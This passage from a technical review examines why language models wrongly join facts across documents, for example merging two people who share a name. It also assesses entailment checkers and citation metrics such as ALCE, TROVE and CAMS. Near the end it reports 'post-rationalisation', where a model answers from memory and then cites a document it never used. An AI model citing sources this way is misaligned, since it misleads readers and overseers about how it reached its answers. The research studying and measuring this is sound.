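With 20 pairs, the model used position well at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour, and the positional signal spread to neighbouring pairs. There, the model relied more on the other two methods. The researchers found this pattern in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. When they put about 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of filler between the pairs in one small model, the link through wording also weakened, and the positional signal almost vanished for most of the first half of the list.

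### When binding fails

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured how many pairs a model can keep track of. They listed people or things, each paired with one task, then added distracting text and asked for one of the tasks. Their threshold was the number of pairs at which accuracy fell below the midpoint between chance and the model's accuracy on a single pair. Across 29 open models of up to 12 billion parameters, this threshold ranged from 3 to 24, the highest value the test could register. The median was 3 for models trained with older methods and 16 for those trained with newer methods.

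Larger models did not always have a higher capacity. The threshold stayed between 3 and 6 pairs in five Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Recall has already fallen considerably at that threshold, so errors begin with fewer pairs.

Long documents make errors more likely. According to *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026), so do a larger number of competing records and records that a model can easily confuse. Ten short profiles of finance directors may therefore cause more errors than one profile in a long report on another subject.

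A model can also answer wrongly even though the right answer is available inside it. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave models eight pairs and looked at the questions the models got wrong. A probe of the models' internal numbers recovered the right answer to about 32% of these questions, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight. Shifting those numbers towards the probe's answer raised accuracy in all eight models, by an average of 17 percentage points, but it also turned between 3% and 36% of the right answers into wrong ones.

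*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a simpler repair. Qwen2.5-3B got none of 400 questions right when the relevant pair was far back in the text, but 399 right when the researchers repeated the pair near the question. A research agent could try something similar by listing each person's facts before writing its report. But if it listed Notes A and C under one heading for "Ana Quorle", it would treat the two women as one person at that step. The study used mostly artificial tasks, and it leaves open how well the results apply to ordinary documents.

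In *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also found that a model can represent the role each part of a prompt plays, but that this information doesn't reliably control the answer. In their analysis, a part of the prompt reliably controls the answer only if its contributions are strong enough and mostly push the answer in the same direction.

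Some newer models have overcome at least one binding problem. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave models sentences such as "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food", where "food" belongs to both people. They then added a second sentence that swapped the roles and changed the food to drinks, and asked what Bob prepared. Most models struggled, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could answer correctly. Even among the older models that Ravulapalli and colleagues tested, Qwen2.5-14B answered 97.9% of questions correctly with eight pairs. The capacity figures for small open models are therefore a poor guide to the limits of current commercial products.

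### When familiar patterns override the text

A model can combine true facts into a false statement because one part of a question is much more familiar to it than another. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) named this *knowledge overshadowing* in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*. In an example from a follow-up, *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025), a model asked for a famous singer in North Korea answered "Kim Jong Un". "North Korea" and "famous" were so strongly associated with the country's leader that "singer" had too little effect on the answer.

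For the follow-up, the researchers trained models on artificial sequences in which one pattern was 2 to 100 times as common as a competing one. They measured how often a model gave the common answer where the rare one was right, as a share of how often it gave the common answer correctly. This rate, R, followed a logarithmic rule:

R = α × log(P / P₀)

P is how many times as common the dominant pattern is, and α and P₀ are constants. Under this rule, the error rate rises as much when P goes from 2 to 10 as when it goes from 10 to 50. The rate was also higher in larger models and when the distinguishing words made up a smaller part of the sentence. The researchers found the same rule after fine-tuning models of up to 13 billion parameters on invented facts in ordinary language.

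These experiments mostly concern competition between patterns learned in training. A clear statement in a document is harder to override. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that, when a single document contradicted what a model had learned, four out of five models followed the document 94–100% of the time. Overshadowing therefore seems a weak explanation for errors about what a document plainly states. It is more plausible when the model has no statement to follow, as with the notes, which don't specify whether the two Quorles are the same person.

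Researchers have tried to weaken the influence of memory. Zhang and colleagues hide part of the prompt, see how the model's predictions change, and then give the hidden words more weight. This improved results by 18.3% on NQ-Swap, a test in which passages contain altered answers. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on anonymised text. One with 3 billion parameters answered 3.8% of factual questions from memory, while a version trained on ordinary text answered 40.3%. These models' confidence in their answers about supplied passages was also more accurate. Neither method has been shown to prevent a model from joining two unrelated documents.

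### How far this explains Claim 2

The mistake in Claim 2, that someone whom a court had fined for insider trading signed the charter, is to treat the name "Ana Quorle" as belonging to one woman. An ordinary binding error would instead attach a fact to the wrong name, for instance by saying that the court fined Norrick Freight. Claim 2 keeps the fine with the name given in Note C. Three short notes should also be well within the capacity of a recent model.

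Binding could still contribute. If a model finds facts by matching a name, "Ana Quorle" matches both the finance director and the woman in court. But Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave every person in a list a different name, as did Ravulapalli and Chadha, so their experiments do not test what happens when two people share a name.

Overshadowing does not fit well either, because Ana Quorle is an invented name with no familiar facts attached. It would fit better if one of the two women were famous.

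Out-of-context reasoning offers a more plausible explanation, though nobody in these studies tested it. In ordinary writing, two mentions of the same unusual full name in related texts usually refer to one person. A model could learn this regularity as readily as the one between cities and languages. Relying on it would usually give the right answer, and a similar habit supports Claim 1, where the finance director in Notes A and B is the same person. But a search engine may have returned Notes A and C only because they share a name. In that case the regularity is much less reliable, and the model may not have learned the difference in training. Claim 3, that Norrick won the charter because of Quorle's past, could come from a comparable habit, since stories about scandals and contracts often connect the two.

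An experiment could distinguish between these explanations. If overloaded binding causes the merging, merging should become more common as the documents mention more people. If the cause is a learned habit about names, merging should occur even with two short notes, and a model that had learned the habit well would merge common names less often than rare ones. If the cause is overshadowing, merging should depend on how famous one of the namesakes is.

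The causes of real errors are harder to identify. The merged answers in *AmbigDocs* could reflect weak binding, a tendency to give one answer per name, or both. In the Munich case, the word "scam" in the search may have outweighed the publisher's name, much as "North Korea" outweighed "singer". The overstated conclusions of research agents seem to have other causes too, since Singha Roy and colleagues more than halved them by supplying full documents and better instructions, without retraining the models.

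## Can entailment checkers tell valid inferences from false connections?

An entailment checker could catch a false connection after another model has written it. But checkers usually judge whether a claim as a whole has support, and a false connection can fail because of a single linking premise that the claim never mentions. Current checkers are useful, but they still accept some inferences that lack a linking premise and reject some sound ones.

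### From text to verdict

*FactCG* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) counts a claim as supported if an ordinary reader would agree that it is true according to the document. Its checker reads the document and the claim together and gives the claim a score between 0 and 1. The claim passes if its score reaches a chosen threshold, which *PrefixNLI* (Harary, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) sets at 0.5. Raising the threshold rejects more unsupported claims but also more supported ones, and it does not change how the checker ranks claims.

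Checkers differ mainly in how much text they compare with the claim at once. SummaC, a family of checkers from 2022, compares the claim with one sentence of the document at a time, and its simplest version keeps the best score. Later checkers use longer pieces of text. FactCG, for example, uses pieces of up to about 550 tokens and also keeps the highest score. If a claim needs two facts from different pieces, no single piece supports it.

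In *VeriTrail*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) give the example of a report that claims a company bought two startups in 2020 to help it expand into healthcare. One text mentions the first purchase, another mentions the second, and a third describes a strategy of buying companies to move into healthcare. No text is enough alone, but they count the three together as support. The inference still needs a linking premise that both purchases followed the strategy.

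A checker can also split the claim into parts. VeriTrail would separate the two purchases from their purpose, but it uses the parts only to find evidence, then judges the whole claim. Other checkers search for evidence beyond the documents they receive.

### Why no threshold separates Claims 1 and 2

The scores below are illustrative. They show what the first two designs might do with the notes about Port Ebble Ferries.

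| Text compared with the claim | Claim 1: Quorle signed the charter | Claim 2: someone fined for insider trading signed it |
|---|---|---|
| Note A (the appointment) | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Note B (the charter) | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Note C (the fine) | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Best single note | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| All three notes together | 0.91 | 0.93 |

Note B reports the signing without naming Quorle, and Note C reports the fine without mentioning the charter. A checker that reads one note at a time therefore rejects both claims, even though Claim 1 is sound. If it reads the notes together, it accepts both, because the name in Note C matches the name in Note A. In this example Claim 2 scores slightly higher because it repeats more of the notes' wording, so any threshold low enough to accept Claim 1 would also accept Claim 2.

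Splitting Claim 2 into parts would not expose the problem. The notes separately support that Quorle signed the charter and that a court fined Quorle for insider trading, but the two Quorles may be different women.

A stricter standard would not help either. VeriTrail accepts a claim only if a careful reader would infer it without relying on assumptions or outside knowledge. Read literally, this standard excludes both claims, because Claim 2 assumes that the two Quorles are one person and Claim 1 assumes that she was still finance director in May.

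Instructions to check for complete coverage have a similar gap. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a model to label a passage "partial" if it establishes only a premise the claim needs, and to accept a claim only if the cited passages establish all of it. For Claim 2, a model could label all three notes "partial" and conclude that together they cover the appointment, the charter and the fine. The claim does not mention the identity premise, so the model might not check whether the notes support it.

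A better test would have the checker score each linking premise separately. One premise is "The Ana Quorle whom the court fined is the finance director of Port Ebble Ferries", which the notes support only with a shared name. Another is "Quorle was still finance director on 20 May", which no note states but which is probable because less than twelve weeks had passed. The checker would need to give these premises different probabilities, because rejecting every unstated premise would reject both claims again. *SAFE* (2026) describes a verifier that does part of this by checking each step of a chain of reasoning against the evidence.

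None of these studies tested checkers on namesakes. A strong recent model might flag the identity as uncertain without prompting, so the table shows a weakness in the method rather than a measured failure of a particular product.

### Training a checker to notice a missing link

Lei and colleagues suspected that earlier checkers had been trained on claims that were too simple. They used GPT-4o to turn documents into graphs, in which each link joins two people, places or things and describes their relationship, and counted how many connected links each claim needed. Across three kinds of task, between 49% and 57% of the supported claims written by language models needed at least two connected links, compared with only 29% of the artificial claims used to train MiniCheck, an earlier checker.

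They built harder training examples from the same kind of graph:

1. GPT-4o extracts the links from a document.
2. A program picks a chain of three or four links.
3. GPT-4o writes a claim that mentions everything in the chain. The document supports this claim.
4. GPT-4o removes one of the links from the document. The altered document no longer supports the claim.

For instance, a document might report that a ferry company bought a shipyard, that the shipyard built a vessel called the *Tern*, and that the *Tern* later sank. The document supports the claim that the company bought a shipyard whose ship later sank. If GPT-4o deletes the fact that the shipyard built the *Tern*, the document still contains every name but no longer supports the claim. No model has to judge whether the claim is supported, because the deletion determines the label. Lei and colleagues made about 2,000 examples this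 way. They converted another 14,600 from *HotpotQA* and MuSiQue, a similar question set, by rewriting each question and answer as a statement.

They tested the result on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets in which people have judged whether a text supports a claim. It scores checkers by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. Guessing scores 50%. WiCE, one of the 11 datasets, takes claims from Wikipedia and records which source sentences, often more than one, are needed to support each claim.

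| Checker | Average of 11 datasets | WiCE |
|---|---|---|
| SummaC, simplest version | 70.0% | 63.9% |
| MiniCheck, same base model as FactCG | 74.1% | 76.5% |
| GPT-4o | 75.9% | 78.5% |
| FactCG | 77.2% | 80.9% |

Without the new examples, FactCG's average fell by 3.1 points. The gain is encouraging for a model with under a billion parameters, but Lei and colleagues chose the best threshold for each dataset on separate validation data, which someone checking a mixture of documents could not do.

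Their other experiment, which bears more directly on false connections, took supported WiCE claims that depend on several source sentences and deleted one of those sentences. A checker that follows the chain should accept the claim with the full source and reject it with the altered one. The version of FactCG in the table did both for only 34% of the claims, and MiniCheck for 27%. Flipping a coin for each verdict would give 25%. After the deletion, FactCG still accepted 55% of the claims it had accepted with the full source.

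Some altered sources may have contained other evidence that the annotators overlooked, and larger models may do better. But a fabricated association also lacks a link in its supporting evidence, and these checkers often accepted claims with a missing link when the rest of the evidence was present.

FactCG's training examples also leave out the Quorle problem. They teach a checker to notice when a text no longer states how two things are related, but the methods for generating them never deliberately give two people in a document the same name. A checker could learn from all of these examples and still treat a matching name as proof of identity.

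### The best checkers in November 2026

By November 2026, the five highest averages on the public LLM-AggreFact leaderboard belonged to *decision models*, which answer a fixed question with a probability instead of writing text. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) compared these models with the product of the same name, which their company sells. The product sends questions about each part of a claim to up to three models and combines their answers by a fixed rule. Evidence against a claim counts only if two models agree on it.

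| Checker | Average of 11 datasets | WiCE |
|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 79.5% | 81.9% |
| nimble-v4-max (Bespoke Labs) | 79.5% | 87.1% |
| Clef (Cloudflare) | 79.0% | 85.8% |
| Decider v1.2 (Perplexity) | 78.7% | 87.1% |
| Jev 1.13.0 (TypeSafe) | 78.7% | 83.9% |
| d1-ultra (Liquid AI) | 78.5% | 82.7% |

The averages are too close to rank these systems, since the 95% interval for GauntletScore's average is about two points wide. The WiCE scores are the leaderboard's closest result for cross-source claims, but WiCE has only 358 test claims, and it is easier to tell whether sentences refer to the same thing and the same time when they come from one source than when they come from several. GauntletScore has functions for weighing multiple sources and checking causal claims, but Hobbs and Hinson switched them off for the test.

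Stricter checking rejects more unsupported claims, but also more supported ones. On WiCE, one of GauntletScore's component models accepted 88% of supported claims by itself and rejected 83% of unsupported ones. The full system accepted 71% and rejected 93%. In a sample of its WiCE errors, GauntletScore often rejected a fair paraphrase or did not confirm a claim because a trivial detail was missing. Many valid inferences are also worded differently from their sources, so a strict checker could wrongly reject them too.

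Even a checker with good average rates can raise mostly false alarms. Across all 11 datasets, GauntletScore accepted 82% of supported claims and rejected 77% of unsupported ones. Suppose a report contains 100 claims and the sources fail to support ten of them. At those rates, the checker would flag about eight of the ten unsupported claims and about 16 of the 90 supported ones, so about two-thirds of its flags would be wrong.

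Larger models also seem to do better on claims that need several steps of reasoning. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) tested 12 general language models and a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck, and found that MiniCheck fell well behind the larger models on these claims.

### When the evidence is spread over many documents

Metropolitansky and Larson tested checkers on 560 claims from answers about the news. A system had written the answers from 1,479 articles, so the evidence for a claim could be in several places. One checker, VeriTrail, works backwards through the system's intermediate summaries. At each stage it selects relevant sentences, judges the claim against them, and moves on to the texts from which those summaries came. It stops when it reaches the articles or has rejected the claim a set number of times in a row.

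| Method | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, stops after one rejection | 76% | 90% | 83% |
| VeriTrail, stops after three rejections | 97% | 56% | 76% |
| GPT-4o with the 15 most similar passages | 91% | 58% | 74% |
| MiniCheck 7B, pieces of about 32,000 tokens | 95% | 43% | 69% |
| AlignScore, pieces of about 350 tokens | 70% | 55% | 63% |
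| Gemini 1.5 Pro with all the articles | 45% | 70% | 58% |
| INFUSE, ranked sentences | 0.3% | 100% | 50% |

INFUSE collects the sentences most closely related to a claim and stops when adding another makes the claim look less settled. Here it rejected almost every claim. Giving Gemini 1.5 Pro all the articles at once also worked poorly, so reading sources together helps only if the checker can find the relevant passages. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones probably handle long inputs better.

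Choosing between VeriTrail's two settings involves the same tradeoff as choosing a threshold. One setting accepts nearly all the supported claims but misses 44% of the unsupported ones. The other rejects 90% of the unsupported claims but also rejects almost a quarter of the supported ones.

VeriTrail also helps prevent one form of mistaken identity. Outside its article, a sentence such as "He served as its CEO from 2006-2010" doesn't identify the person or the company. So when VeriTrail checks a claim against the original articles, it includes the passage surrounding the selected sentences. This helps show who or what a pronoun refers to, but it doesn't help distinguish two people with the same full name.

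A checker that searches for more evidence is more likely to tell namesakes apart, because it might find the age or former employer of the Quorle in court. *DeepFact* introduced DeepFact-Eval, a checker of this kind for research reports. It reads the whole report to establish what a claim means, then searches for relevant documents and summarises them. It then asks detailed questions about each document to recover facts that the summaries left out, and searches again if it still lacks enough evidence.

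The researchers compared it with other checkers on 621 claims from 15 reports. All the systems in the table used GPT-4.1.

| Checker | Accuracy | Accepted claims that were supported | Supported claims accepted | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIRE, the best conventional pipeline | 58.5% | 69.2% | 58.3% | negligible |
| GPT-Researcher, the best earlier research agent | 69.1% | 66.7% | 98.9% | $0.18 |
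| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 85.7% | 88.2% | $1.16 |

Conventional pipelines break a text into simple facts and compare them with search snippets. The claims in research reports seldom match a single passage, so these pipelines often found no match and rejected supported claims. About 59% of the test claims were supported, so accepting every claim would have matched FIRE's accuracy. GPT-Researcher, by contrast, accepted unsupported claims when it found documents on the same topic. DeepFact-Eval's detailed questions let it reject many of those claims while still accepting most of the supported ones.

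Spending alone does not explain the difference. GPT-Researcher's deeper search cost $0.28 per claim but did not improve its accuracy. DeepFact-Eval reached 76.3% accuracy at $0.21 per claim by checking related claims in groups of ten, and 87.2% when it ran on GPT-5.

Unlike VeriTrail, this method compares claims with the wider literature, not only with the sources the writer used. If that literature showed that the two Quorles were the same woman, the method would accept Claim 2, even though the model that wrote the claim had only guessed. That is useful for checking whether a report is right, but it would hide how often a model fabricates associations.

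### How reliable are the human labels?

All these scores measure agreement with human judgements. *DeepFact* also tested its human judges, by hiding claims with known answers among those they were labelling. The judges had doctoral-level expertise and worked on reports in their own fields, but they got only 60.8% of the hidden claims right. More than four-fifths of these claims contained a planted error, and most of the judges' mistakes were failures to notice one.

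The researchers then let AI agents challenge the labels by submitting their own verdicts with evidence. For each challenge, a specialist kept the verdict with the stronger case. Accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4% after the first round of challenges, 85.3% after the second and 90.9% after the third. Specialists corrected far more of their own mistakes than the agents introduced.

This procedure improved the labels but also favours DeepFact-Eval, which made the challenges in the second and third rounds, so some of the labels it was later tested against reflect its own arguments. The researchers acknowledge that repeated challenges could gradually fit the labels to a challenger's way of reasoning, and plan for experts to recheck the labels after enough changes. The known answers to the hidden claims did not depend on the agents, so the rise to 90.9% is better evidence than the gap between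 DeepFact-Eval and its rivals.

Older datasets have similar problems. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check summaries from two widely used collections. Two of the researchers then reviewed cases where the models and the original label did not all agree. When both models contradicted the label, the reviewers sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases from one collection and 55 of 63 from the other.

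That result may overstate the errors in the labels. The reviewers saw explanations for the models' answers but not for the original labels, which gave the models' answers an advantage. The two reviewers also agreed only 88% and 83% of the time before discussing their differences. And reviewing only disputed cases cannot reveal mistakes that the models and the original annotators shared. The same caution applies to *DeepFact*'s review of an older set of scientific claims, which raised its checker's estimated accuracy from 84.6% to 94.7%.

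*SAFE* found that datasets built for reasoning over several passages can also contain questions whose supposedly sufficient passages lack a fact needed to reach the answer. A checker that correctly reported the missing fact would be marked wrong on those questions. *Verifying the Verifiers* found that wrong and ambiguous labels can substantially change how checkers rank, which makes a half-point lead on a leaderboard even less meaningful.

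### Mistakes or a real grey zone?

People sometimes seem to disagree about an inference for reasons other than carelessness. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski collected an average of 39 ratings for each of 496 sentence pairs. Raters used a slider to show how likely the second sentence was if the first was true. If they had differed only through inattention, their ratings should have clustered around one point. For 20% of the pairs, the ratings formed a substantial second cluster, and these patterns also predicted ratings that the researchers had set aside.

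Some of the disagreements were about identity. For one pair, people disagreed about whether two descriptions could refer to the same scene. For another, they disagreed about what an ambiguous expression referred to, while a language model gave a confident answer. Ratings varied more when the researchers showed people full paragraphs instead of single sentences. This finding is tentative because the extra reading may have tired the raters, but it gives no reason to expect that adding documents will produce agreement.

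Metropolitansky and Larson let annotators mark a judgement as uncertain, and measured agreement between annotators on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.68 for claims that nobody had marked as uncertain and 0.38 for the rest. The researchers reviewed the disagreements and found that some were mistakes and others were reasonable differences in interpretation.

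A simple label also may not show which question the annotator answered. Valjakka and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 the same prompt, which told them to look for content that a reference answer did not support. Measured against human judgments of factual correctness, GPT-5.4 raised 381 false alarms on 900 answers and Claude Opus 4.7 raised 84. When the prompt asked about correctness instead, the counts fell to 76 and 54. Much of the gap between the two models came from how they interpreted the criterion.

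If disagreement is mostly annotator error, yes-or-no labels are adequate, but labelling needs more time, checks against known answers and evidence-backed challenges. Checkers should then match the corrected labels. If careful people disagree because the cases are unclear, a single label is falsely precise, and a checker trained on it will learn to be too confident. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski propose that models predict the whole spread of judgements. Ding and colleagues instead put claims that need outside knowledge in a separate class, and found that models without access to that knowledge struggled to detect the false ones.

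Both explanations are partly right, and cross-source claims probably have both problems. Suppose 90 out of 100 readers accept Claim 1 and 60 accept Claim 2. A majority vote would label both claims supported. Recording the percentages would preserve the difference, but it would not show whether the 60 readers had judged the two Quorles to be the same woman or had never considered that they might be two different women.

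Annotators could record that directly by naming the premise their answer depends on, as Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis asked their experts to do. The label for Claim 2 would then be "supported if both notes refer to the same Ana Quorle". People who disagree about the claim could agree on that label, and a checker trained on such labels would learn which premise to test.

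## What can citations show about a claim drawn from several documents?

Someone reading a research report sees its sentences and citations, but not a checker's verdict or an annotator's note about a missing premise. Citations can show where each fact came from, but they usually don't show the premise that joins the facts, so a false connection can have the same kind of citations as a sound inference.

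### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a standard for citations called *Attributable to Identified Sources*. A system supplies a sentence, s, and the source passages cited for it, P. The sentence meets the standard if a typical listener would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to P, s".

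Annotators first work out what the sentence means in context. If a chatbot has been discussing George Harrison's first solo album and answers "he was 25 years old", they judge the fuller statement that Harrison was 25 when the album came out. They do this before seeing the source, because the source might help them guess what an unclear pronoun meant. A sentence with an unclear "she" therefore fails before they check it against the source. A sentence that names "Ana Quorle" would probably pass this first step even if two women share the name, because a full name looks complete.

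P can contain several passages, and the standard allows reasoning across them. One example adds the running times of three films, 178, 179 and 201 minutes, to get 558 minutes for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy. The reader must know that these films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures refer to the cinema versions. Both are linking premises. Rashkin and colleagues list the example as difficult because background knowledge varies from person to person.

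They also told annotators to assume nothing beyond what the text conveys. Read literally, that instruction excludes both the film total and Claim 1, which VeriTrail's rule against assumptions also excludes. An ordinary listener would probably accept "According to Notes A and B, Quorle signed the charter". But they might also accept "According to Notes A, B and C, someone whom a court had fined for insider trading signed the charter". That wording attributes to the notes a connection that appears in none of them.

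### Scoring the citations for Claims 1 and 2

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, turned this idea into an automatic test called ALCE. An entailment model compares each sentence with the passages it cites, and the test produces two scores:

- *Citation recall* is 1 if the sentence has at least one citation and all its cited passages together entail it. Otherwise it is 0.
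- *Citation precision* is 1 for a citation if the sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not "irrelevant". A citation is irrelevant if its passage doesn't support the sentence alone and the other cited passages support the sentence without it.

ALCE averages recall over sentences and precision over citations. Because it checks a claim against the combined passages, a claim drawn from several sources can pass even if it would fail in the DeepTRACE audit, which required one source to support the whole statement.

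Suppose a report cites Notes A and B for Claim 1, that Quorle signed the charter, and all three notes for Claim 2, that someone with a fine for insider trading signed it. Suppose also that the entailment model treats a shared name as a shared identity. Its verdicts would be:

| Passages | Claim 1 | Claim 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Any one note | Not supported | Not supported |
| A and B | Supported | Not supported |
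| A and C | Not supported | Not supported |
| B and C | Not supported | Not supported |
| A, B and C | Supported | Supported |

Claim 1 has a recall of 1 because Notes A and B together support it. Removing either note leaves the claim unsupported, so both citations count and precision is 2/2. Claim 2 also has a recall of 1, and its precision is 3/3 because removing any of its three notes leaves it unsupported. Both claims get perfect scores, although Claim 2 has no citation for the premise that the two Quorles are the same woman.

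Adding evidence for that premise could lower the score. Suppose the report also cites Note D, a population register that lists only one Ana Quorle. Note D doesn't mention the fine or the charter, so it can't support Claim 2 alone, and the entailment model had accepted the claim without it. ALCE would count Note D as irrelevant, and precision would fall to 3/4. If the entailment model had instead rejected the claim because the first three notes left the identity uncertain, Claim 2 would have had a recall of 0 with three notes and 1 with four, and all four citations would have counted. The metric therefore gives credit for evidence about identity only if the entailment model rejects the claim without it.

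Gao and colleagues acknowledge a related flaw. Their entailment model can't recognise partial support, so ALCE may penalise a passage that supports part of a sentence if other passages cover the same part. ALCE's results matched human judgements for 85.1% of sentences on recall and 77.6% of citations on precision. They also note that their questions don't cover multi-step reasoning, so a system's ALCE score is weak evidence of how well it cites claims that need such reasoning. On one set of questions, copying out the top search result scored 99.4% on both measures but answered fewer questions correctly than ChatGPT did.

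Some later tests don't score inferences. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scored citations to moments in video and audio. It discarded sentences that reported a reasoning step, such as a conclusion beginning with "Therefore", so that models wouldn't lose points for reasoning that no single moment shows. This is fair to models that reason well, but a false connection in a concluding sentence would also go unscored. Even in the remaining sentences, models often cited the wrong evidence. In the human-labelled results for one set of videos, Gemini 3 Pro answered 86% of the questions correctly but scored only 24.8 out of 100 for attribution.

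### Labelling how the writer used each source

A citation would be more informative if it also showed what the writer did with the source. This is *typed provenance*. Zhu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *TROVE*, trace each sentence of a text to particular source sentences and label each relationship:

- *Quotation* copies all or part of the source sentence.
- *Compression* paraphrases or summarises it.
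- *Inference* draws a conclusion from it.
- *Others* covers the remaining cases, such as contradiction and negation.

One sentence can have several labels, for instance if it quotes one source and compresses two others.

The dataset contains 4,388 English and 811 Chinese sentences from existing collections of summaries and answers. Three search methods found possible sources for each sentence, and GPT-4o chose among them and suggested labels. Eight graduate students then corrected the results and looked for missing sources, which took about 510 hours. Their agreement on the type of relationship, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.49 to 0.62 out of 1 and was lowest for English texts with several source documents.

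Inference was the hardest of the three main types for models to identify. With a search step to narrow down the sources, GPT-4o labelled 299 of 672 inferences correctly and mislabelled 311 as compression. Without that step, it labelled only 168 correctly. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the best overall score of the 11 models, an F1 of about 51% for finding sources and labelling them. These models are now old, but the confusion between inference and compression matters for any system that shows such labels to readers. A reader can check a compression by comparing its wording with the source, but checking an inference also requires working out what else must be true for it to follow.

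*VisProve* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same three main labels to regions of scientific pages, including tables and figures. In its dataset, 77% of the evidence regions were quotations, 3% compressions and 20% inferences. Its best model, with 8 billion parameters, reached an F1 of about 76% for finding the right pages but only 5.5% on the stricter measure of typed evidence. *VisProve* builds on work such as GenProve, in which a model learns to write an answer and its typed provenance together.

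Even perfect labels would not distinguish Claim 1 from Claim 2, because both are inferences from all the notes they cite. The label "inference" shows that the writer drew a conclusion the sources don't state, but not whether that conclusion follows from them. *TROVE* can't show whether such labels help people find false connections either, because Zhu and colleagues used existing texts and their dataset contains no model hallucinations.

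### Choosing the evidence before writing

Many systems write a sentence and then look for something to cite. *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) describes a system that first selects short spans of source text, then writes each sentence from specific spans and cites them. Readers had far less text to search, and the time they needed to check facts fell by almost half.

Each span comes from one document, however, and the system doesn't record when two spans state the same fact. Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, addresses this with a summariser called CAMS, which gives *claim-anchored provenance*. It has five steps:

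1. A language model splits each document into short claims that make sense alone. For each one it copies the exact words that state the claim, and a program finds those words in the document. The program drops any claim whose quotation it cannot find.
2. The system groups matching claims from different documents into clusters. Two claims count as matching only if each entails the other. It also flags pairs of claims that contradict each other.
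3. It selects clusters that seem important and have good support from their own quotations, while avoiding repetition.
4. The language model writes the summary from the selected clusters and ends each sentence with their identifiers. A stored table links every identifier to the original words.
5. A checker compares each sentence, and each fact within it, with those words. The system tries up to two repairs and deletes the sentence if it still fails.

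In Guan's example, three articles reported that the US Food and Drug Administration had put a drug recall in its most serious class. CAMS stated this once and cited all three. The articles gave conflicting accounts of the cause. The company blamed an outside supplier, while investigators traced the contamination to the company's own plant in Ohio. CAMS flagged the conflict, but a model that wrote its summary in one step mentioned only the supplier.

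Guan tested the citations separately from the writing by asking several systems to find the sources of statements from human-written summaries. The table covers 450 statements that human annotators had matched to at least two documents.

| System | Recall of the sources | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| CAMS | 64% | 75% |
| CAMS without clustering | 31% | 62% |
| Attribute First | 38% | 61% |
| Control that always adds a second document | 57% | 55% |

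The control shows that simply citing more documents can raise recall while lowering precision. CAMS did better on both measures, and most of its advantage disappeared without clustering.

In another test, three people judged 255 claims from each system and saw only the cited text. They found full support for 89% of CAMS's claims, 82% of Attribute First's and 68% of those from a model that cited whole passages. Checking a claim took them 9 seconds with CAMS, 14 with Attribute First and 31 with whole passages. Checking may be faster with CAMS partly because its citations are shorter. CAMS costs about eight times as much to run as a single call to a model, so it suits work that someone will check closely.

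The 64% measures how well CAMS gathers evidence spread across documents, but each cluster groups statements of the *same* fact. Claim 1 needs two *different* facts, so its sentence would have to cite one cluster from Note A and another from Note B. CAMS allows this, but the test did not measure it separately. Clustering can also give copied articles too much weight, because the selection step treats a cluster as more important if it contains more documents. Ten copies of one report could push its claim into the summary.

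Guan separates what the design guarantees from what it only encourages. Every sentence leads to real words in a real document, however badly the models perform, but those words may not support the sentence. The remaining risks Guan lists include merging claims wrongly and adding wrong names in the first step, when the model rewrites a claim to make sense on its own. With Note B, for example, the model might replace "the finance director" with "Ana Quorle". The quotation would still be genuine, but the rewritten claim would contain a linking premise that Note B doesn't supply.

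### Whether the model used what it cites

A model can cite a document that supports its answer without having used that document. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation *correct* if the document supports the statement. They call it *faithful* if the system also retrieved the document and the document had a causal effect on the statement. This is stricter than the *reference faithfulness* discussed earlier, which concerned only whether a text supports an answer.

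Wallat and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the capital of Germany. One document names Berlin as the capital, and another praises Berlin's nightlife. A citation to the first document is correct, but it is faithful only if the model took its answer from that document. If the model instead answered from its training and then searched for a document that agreed, the citation is unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues call this *post-rationalisation*. The model might even cite the nightlife document because the word "Berlin" appears in it, much as only a shared name joins Notes A and C. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

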